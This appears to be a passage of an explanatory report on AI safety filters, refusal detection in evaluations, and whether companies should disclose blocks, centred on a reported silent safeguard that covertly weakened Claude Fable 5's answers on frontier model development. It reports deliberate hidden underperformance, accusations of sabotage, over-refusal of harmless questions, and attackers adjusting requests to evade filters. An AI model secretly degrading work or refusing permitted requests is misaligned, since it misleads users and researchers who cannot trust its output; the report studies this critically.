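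Inspect's fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and in batch jobs, Inspect ignores the option and prints a warning. Two evaluators could therefore run the same command on different hosts, and only one would be measuring the service with fallback.

Blocks can also affect grading, because many evaluations use a second model to judge the answers, and that model may have its own filters. For example, the tested model may correctly answer a question about a pathogen, but the grader may refuse to process the answer. Inspect lets evaluators set a different rule for refusals by the grader. Grader refusals should go in a separate column because they aren't failures of the tested model.

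### Errors in automatic refusal detectors

Many filter blocks come with a reason code, but evaluators have to recognise a model-written refusal from its text. They usually search for stock phrases or use another model as a judge. Both methods make mistakes. For example, one judge model labelled Gemini's explanation of two people called Michael Collins a refusal.

Mistakes in detecting refusals matter most when refusals are rare. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 prompts, and a detector catches 90% of refusals but wrongly flags 2% of ordinary answers. The detector would flag 45 refusals and 19 ordinary answers, so the reported refusal rate would be 6.4% instead of 5%, and about 30% of the reported refusals would be answers.

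If the evaluator knows the detector's error rates, the calculation can run backwards:

**true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

With the figures above, this is (0.064 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%. To estimate the error rates, someone has to read a sample of responses by hand, including some that the detector labelled as answers. Reading only the flagged responses would reveal false alarms but not the refusals that the detector missed.

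The correction works only if the error rates from the sample apply to the whole test. A phrase search tuned on one model may miss most of another model's refusals. Filters make this worse because a blocked response may be empty or contain only a fragment, so a search for "I can't help" finds nothing. Evaluators should first use reason codes to separate out filter blocks, then run the detector only on the remaining text.

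Partial answers need their own scoring rule. A model may explain how a toxin affects the body but decline to explain how to make it. One judge may call that a refusal and another an answer, so the evaluator should either define what counts as a refusal or count partial refusals separately.

### What to report

The counts behind a score are more useful than the score, because readers can apply their own scoring rule to them. Readers also need to know which model wrote the answers. The software-security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 in the coding tool Cursor and found that it solved five security problems that no earlier combination of model and agent had solved. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) adds that the testers saw no fallback to Opus 4.8 but hadn't checked thoroughly enough to rule it out.

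Published results rarely include filter settings. LLM Reference's catalogue entry *Agents' Last Exam* notes that Google DeepMind ran Gemini 4 Argon with "safety filters on" and gives the harness and time limit, but it omits which filters were on and how many tasks they stopped.

The date of an evaluation also matters. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* gives Fable 5 a debugging score of 69.67% in June and 50.33% after its return in July. Without dates, these scores would look contradictory.

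The table shows a full report for the 200-question example, with invented details where the example gave none.

| What to report | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Answers from the requested model | 108 correct, 12 wrong |
| Model-written refusals, and how the evaluator detected them | None; one person read all 120 responses |
| Filter blocks, by category and stage | 80: 65 biology and 15 cybersecurity, all before any output |
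| Answers from a substitute, and its name | 80 from the fallback model: 68 correct, 12 wrong |
| Errors, time-outs and refusals by the grader | None |
| Score without fallback | 54% |
| Score with fallback | 88% |
| Range for the model alone | 54% to 94% |
| Requested model, host and region | Full version name; developer's own API; US |
| Filter settings | Developer's defaults; no filters added by the host or the evaluator |
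| Harness, system prompt and retries | Harness version; prompt published in full; no retries |
| Dates of the run | 3–4 November 2026 |

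## What to tell users and researchers about a block

A company that blocks or weakens an answer has to decide how much to tell the user. Details help an honest user find the cause and report a mistake, but they can also help someone evade the filter. Anthropic tried both silence and disclosure within two days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In its launch post of 9 June, Anthropic listed three subjects on which classifiers would redirect a request to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users about every switch.

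Only the 319-page system card mentioned a fourth subject, frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) preserves the original wording, under which Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's activations with "steering vectors", or use a light form of extra training called parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

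Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might not match the power of their models. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and a technical limit would also affect people who ignored the terms.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on a few customers could therefore be much larger than the average. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests, and every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to 30% of those organisations' requests. If those organisations sent more traffic than average, the share would be lower.

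Weakening a model in only one subject is also hard to do without side effects. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model, according to Anthropic's system card. The version Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of apparent distress.

Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they came from both open-source researchers critical of Anthropic and AI safety experts who usually agree with it. Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It now handles flagged requests the same way as those in the other three subjects, by showing a notice in its apps and returning a refusal category in the API.

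Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing such requests. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* commented that the new version had switched to Opus 4.8 while they were checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the reader wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice.

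### The case for silence

Visible blocks help attackers adjust their requests. In the statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly. Making the safeguard invisible let the company launch sooner and, by its own account, with very few false positives. On this view, the invisible version was better for most users because it affected fewer harmless requests.

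But if silence works so well, it is odd that Anthropic didn't use it against cyber attacks and biological weapons, where a successful attacker could do more damage. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises this objection while otherwise trying to make the best case for the policy. Perhaps silence is too dangerous in those fields, since a security team whose model secretly held back might conclude that its software had no flaws. A hidden weakness in someone's training code is less dangerous, but it misleads its owner in the same way.

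It is also unclear whether silence would have fooled the competitors it was meant for. One commenter on the post argued that a capable state or company would soon learn to recognise weakened answers. Another replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen the model's full-strength work on the same subject, but neither commenter offered a test.

In the policy's defense, Anthropic did publish it, so outsiders learned of the safeguard from the company's own document. But Anthropic didn't mark individual answers, which leaves everyone who works near the restricted subject unsure whether the safeguard affected the answers they received.

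Suppose a full-strength answer is poor 10% of the time and a weakened one 60% of the time. A user with the average 0.03% chance of triggering the safeguard could put the probability that a poor answer had been deliberately weakened at about 0.2%. A researcher with a 10% chance of triggering it would have to put it at 40%. The rates are invented, but they show how a safeguard that affects very few requests can make a model nearly useless to some honest researchers.

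### The case for disclosure

Users can report a false positive only if they know that a filter acted. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and getting a visible downgrade. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. The article doesn't establish that complaints led to the fix, but if the safeguard had been silent, users wouldn't have known to complain.

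A company can also find mistakes by reviewing blocked requests itself. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. A random sample of blocks is better evidence than complaints, but a reviewer sees only the text and lacks the user's knowledge of what the work was for. Public complaints also put pressure on a company to fix errors it might otherwise tolerate.

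Researchers need disclosure because they can't say what their results measure if they can't tell whether a safeguard affected an answer. Benchmark scores become doubtful for the same reason. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that much AI safety research, including work on how models represent information internally, is close to model development. Its author asked friends in the field whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell.

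Anthropic could have told only vetted researchers when the safeguard was active. That would have kept the information from most attackers, but it would also have left out students and independent researchers, who are less likely to pass vetting. People reading the published results would have had to trust that someone had checked whether the safeguard was active.

The effect on trust lasted longer than the safeguard. In November 2026, developers accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes a popular post by a developer called Astropulse. He had used Claude to build one image model from his own work and Google's Gemini Neon to build another. He compared the Claude-built model at 24,000 training steps with the Gemini-built model at 4,000. Ordinary mistakes by Claude could explain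 a poor result just as well as sabotage.

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and called June's hidden limits a mistake. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted the next day that Arbus wrote on the company's behalf, but that there was no official statement. The accusations are weak evidence about Claude. But they do show that the silent safeguard made Anthropic's denial harder to believe, because users knew the company had once done something similar and had no way to check it.

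Disclosure doesn't prevent suspicion either. Anthropic had announced its new cybersecurity classifier before users complained in July that the company had "nerfed" Fable 5. But this time a tester could look up which model had answered and find the real cause.

Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, made the same distinction in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run visible filters, however frustrating, but objected to a model that becomes less capable without notice. He asked why the company hadn't used a classifier for AI research too, which it did two days later.

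Disclosure also lets people contest a decision. An appeal over a single blocked question may cost the company more than the answer was worth to the user, who can often rephrase the question or try another model. Attackers can appeal as well. These are good reasons not to promise a human review of every block, but they are much weaker when repeated blocks could end an organisation's access, or when a filter has wrongly flagged a family photograph as child abuse.

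### Levels of disclosure

The arguments above are mostly about whether to admit that a safeguard acted. A company that admits this can still choose how much else to reveal.

| What the company discloses | What a user can conclude | What a developer can conclude | What an auditor can conclude | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Very little; a weakened answer looks like the model's best | Only what repeated tests suggest | Nothing without internal records | None |
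| A generic message | The service refused | The request failed, for unknown reasons | How often requests fail | Attackers learn which attempts failed |
| The category | Which subject the service reported | Which of the app's topics cause trouble | How blocks divide among subjects | Attackers learn which rule to work around |
| The layer and its owner | Whether the model or a filter acted, and whom to contact | Whose settings to check | How often each layer acts first | Usually small |
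| The score | Little, without an explanation | How close the request was to the threshold | Whether the threshold is sensible | High; attackers can measure small improvements |
| False-positive rates | How far to trust blocks in general | How many mistaken blocks to expect | Whether the published rates match a sample | Small, if the company publishes only totals |

The name of the layer that blocked the request is probably the most useful thing to add to a generic message. With it, the user can tell whether the model or a filter was responsible, but learns almost nothing about the boundary between what the filter allows and what it blocks. A company can also name the layer without naming a sensitive category.

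The risk of publishing a filter's scores depends on who controls the filter. Google returns scores for the four categories that customers can adjust. Hiding these scores would protect little, because customers can turn those filters off. A filter against weapons research exists partly to stop the customer, so it is better to share its scores only with auditors.

Published error rates are useful only if the company defines them. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. Its filter blocks 40 of the harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. Three percentages describe this filter:

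- It blocks 1% of all requests.
- It blocks 0.6% of harmless requests, which is its false-positive rate.
- 60% of its blocks are mistakes.

A company could quote whichever figure sounded best. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, measured how often the safeguards acted but didn't show how often they were wrong.

### What a bill reveals

Developers can learn something about a filter's errors from a pricing rule, though not the error rate. Anthropic charges for early refusals only in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, where it measures few false positives. A developer can infer that Anthropic is more worried about charging people by mistake for cybersecurity blocks. If Anthropic later adds cybersecurity to the list, that would suggest the cybersecurity classifier has become more accurate or harmless requests trigger it less often.

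A filter that makes few mistakes overall can still be wrong in a large share of the cases it flags, though. If the filter for frontier model development flagged 0.1% of requests, it could produce at most 1,000 false positives in a million requests, even if every flag was mistaken. Researchers can only judge whether a flag on their request was probably correct if the share of flags that are mistaken is published.

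The charge's stated purpose is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents, so 10,000 attempts cost $200. At 200,000 tokens each, they would cost $20,000. The charge is therefore a weak deterrent for short requests and a stronger one for long ones, but an honest user with a long document also pays more for an empty answer.

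Blocks that arrive partway through an answer reveal nothing in this way, because Anthropic charges for them in every category.

### What EU law requires

As of December 2026, EU law doesn't clearly oblige a company to explain why a chatbot refused a request. The nearest duty is in Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. A hosting service that restricts a user's information because that information is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must cover the facts, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and ways to challenge the decision.

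Whether this applies to a chatbot depends partly on whether the chatbot is a hosting service. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services that transmit, cache or host information, and was not written for systems that generate text. *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT qualifies as a host because it stores users' inputs and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure. It also argues that search engines in general are hosting services, though the DSA is ambiguous on this point.

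On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot classified this way and that OpenAI had four months to comply. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million (PPC Land, 2026).

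The designation doesn't settle whether Article 17's duty to give reasons applies, since that article covers hosting services of any size. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, the duty applies regardless of designation, including to smaller chatbots that store what their users write.

Even then, Article 17 probably wouldn't cover most filter blocks. It concerns information that the user provided, such as a post that a platform removes or makes harder to find. An output filter restricts text from the company's own model. When a request filter stops a prompt, the prompt may remain in the user's history, and the service has only declined to act on it. A lawyer could argue that blocking the prompt suspends part of the service because of what the user wrote, but that stretches a rule designed for removed posts and closed accounts.

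The duty fits better when a company acts against a user's content or access, as OpenAI would if it removed a custom GPT that a user had shared or suspended an account because of the user's prompts. The DSA also requires reasons for "shadow banning", where a platform hides someone's posts without saying so. Silently weakening an answer is similar, but the duty may not cover it, because the answer is the company's text rather than the user's.

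The DSA also requires regular public reports on content moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. This is close to requiring companies to publish false-positive rates. But the DSA defines moderation in terms of information from users, so a company could report on its request filters and leave out its output filters.

The law firm Burges Salmon thinks ChatGPT's designation depends on what the service does, and expects the designation to extend to other services with search features and many EU users. But the decision covers ChatGPT, so it doesn't directly help a developer whose app uses a model through an API.

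The EU AI Act governs general-purpose models and AI-generated content, while the DSA governs ChatGPT as a service, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. Under the AI Act, a model's developer must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A hidden safeguard is arguably one of those limitations, but the developer might satisfy the rule with a general description in the documentation, without notifying the person whose answer the safeguard weakened.

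The Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions about them that rely on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. That right wouldn't normally cover a refusal to answer a chemistry question.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most powerful models should report their safety measures to the EU's AI Office. They may omit from the public summary anything that would make those measures less effective. The code also says developers should limit outputs that infringe copyright and accept complaints from rights holders. It provides no similar channel for a songwriter whose own lyrics trigger the filter.

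### Audits and access for researchers

Outsiders can't audit a rare silent safeguard just by sending requests. If it affects 0.03% of traffic, a tester would have to send about 3,300 typical requests, on average, to trigger it once, and wouldn't recognise the weakened answer. An auditor needs the company's records and a way to run the same request with the safeguard off.

With that access, the auditor could take a random sample of blocked requests and judge which ones the company's policy allows. If the policy allowed 120 out of 400, about 30% of all blocks would be mistakes, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. A separate sample of answered requests would help show what the filter misses, though harmful requests may be so rare that the auditor would have to look for them deliberately. For a silent safeguard, the auditor would also compare weakened and full-strength answers to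 the same requests. The company could publish the results without revealing its thresholds.

The EU can require some of this under the DSA. Very large services must pay for an independent audit every year and give vetted researchers access to data for studying risks to society. These duties will apply to ChatGPT when its compliance period ends. Auditors check whether a company meets its DSA obligations, so they will measure mistaken blocks only if they treat overblocking as part of the risk to freedom of expression. Researchers who ask for blocked conversations will also face a privacy problem, because people put medical and other personal details in their prompts.

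With some exceptions, developers following the code of practice should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safety measures. An evaluator could then send the same requests to both versions to separate the model's ability from the effect of its safeguards. The code addresses severe risks, though, so a developer could follow it without letting anyone study why a filter blocks history homework.

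Anthropic already lets selected outside testers use versions of its models with and without the training that teaches them to refuse. It uses their findings when deciding whether to launch a model. Because Anthropic chooses the testers, this testing is weaker than an audit a regulator can demand. Lambert wants companies to go further and develop safeguards with public researchers, based on shared information.

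*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* ends with a passage about the policy that Fable 5 generated. The passage recommends independent audits of what silent interventions target, and some way to tell verified users when an intervention affects them. Fable 5 had found critical articles through a web search, so the passage isn't independent support for either idea. Telling verified users is still a sensible compromise where a company has a strong reason not to notify everyone.

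### A model block notice

The toxicology student in the first example saw only "I can't help with that" after the host's violence filter had flagged a photograph in a lecture handout. The study app could have displayed this instead:

> **We couldn't complete your request.** An automatic filter run by our cloud provider stopped it before the AI model wrote anything. The filter flagged an image in your attached file as violence, but it did not flag your question. This doesn't mean you broke a rule, because the filter sometimes blocks material the provider allows. If you remove the image, another check could still stop the request. No other model answered in place of the one you chose. If you think this is a mistake, you can choose "Report this block", and we will send reference 4821 to the cloud provider.

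Each part corrects a particular misunderstanding:

| Part of the notice | Misattribution it prevents |
|---|---|
| "An automatic filter" | The model declined, or can't answer questions about toxicology |
| "run by our cloud provider" | The model's developer has a rule against the request |
| "an image in your attached file" | The words "nerve agents" caused the block |
| "as violence" | The filter was looking for weapons research |
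| "sometimes blocks material that the provider allows" | The block proves that the provider's policy forbids the image |
| "another check could still stop the request" | This filter is the only obstacle |
| "No other model answered" | A later answer in the chat came from a weaker substitute |

The notice works only if the host sends the app the name of the filter that acted and what it flagged. If the host returns an error without these details, the app should show "We don't know which check stopped this request" instead of guessing. The app's developer also needs the reason code, the time and the full model name, which can go in a log under the same reference number.

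For suspected child abuse images, the app may have to leave out the category and the flagged file, because these details could warn an offender before the police act. It can still tell the user that a filter stopped the request and offer a review, which is what an innocent parent needs most.
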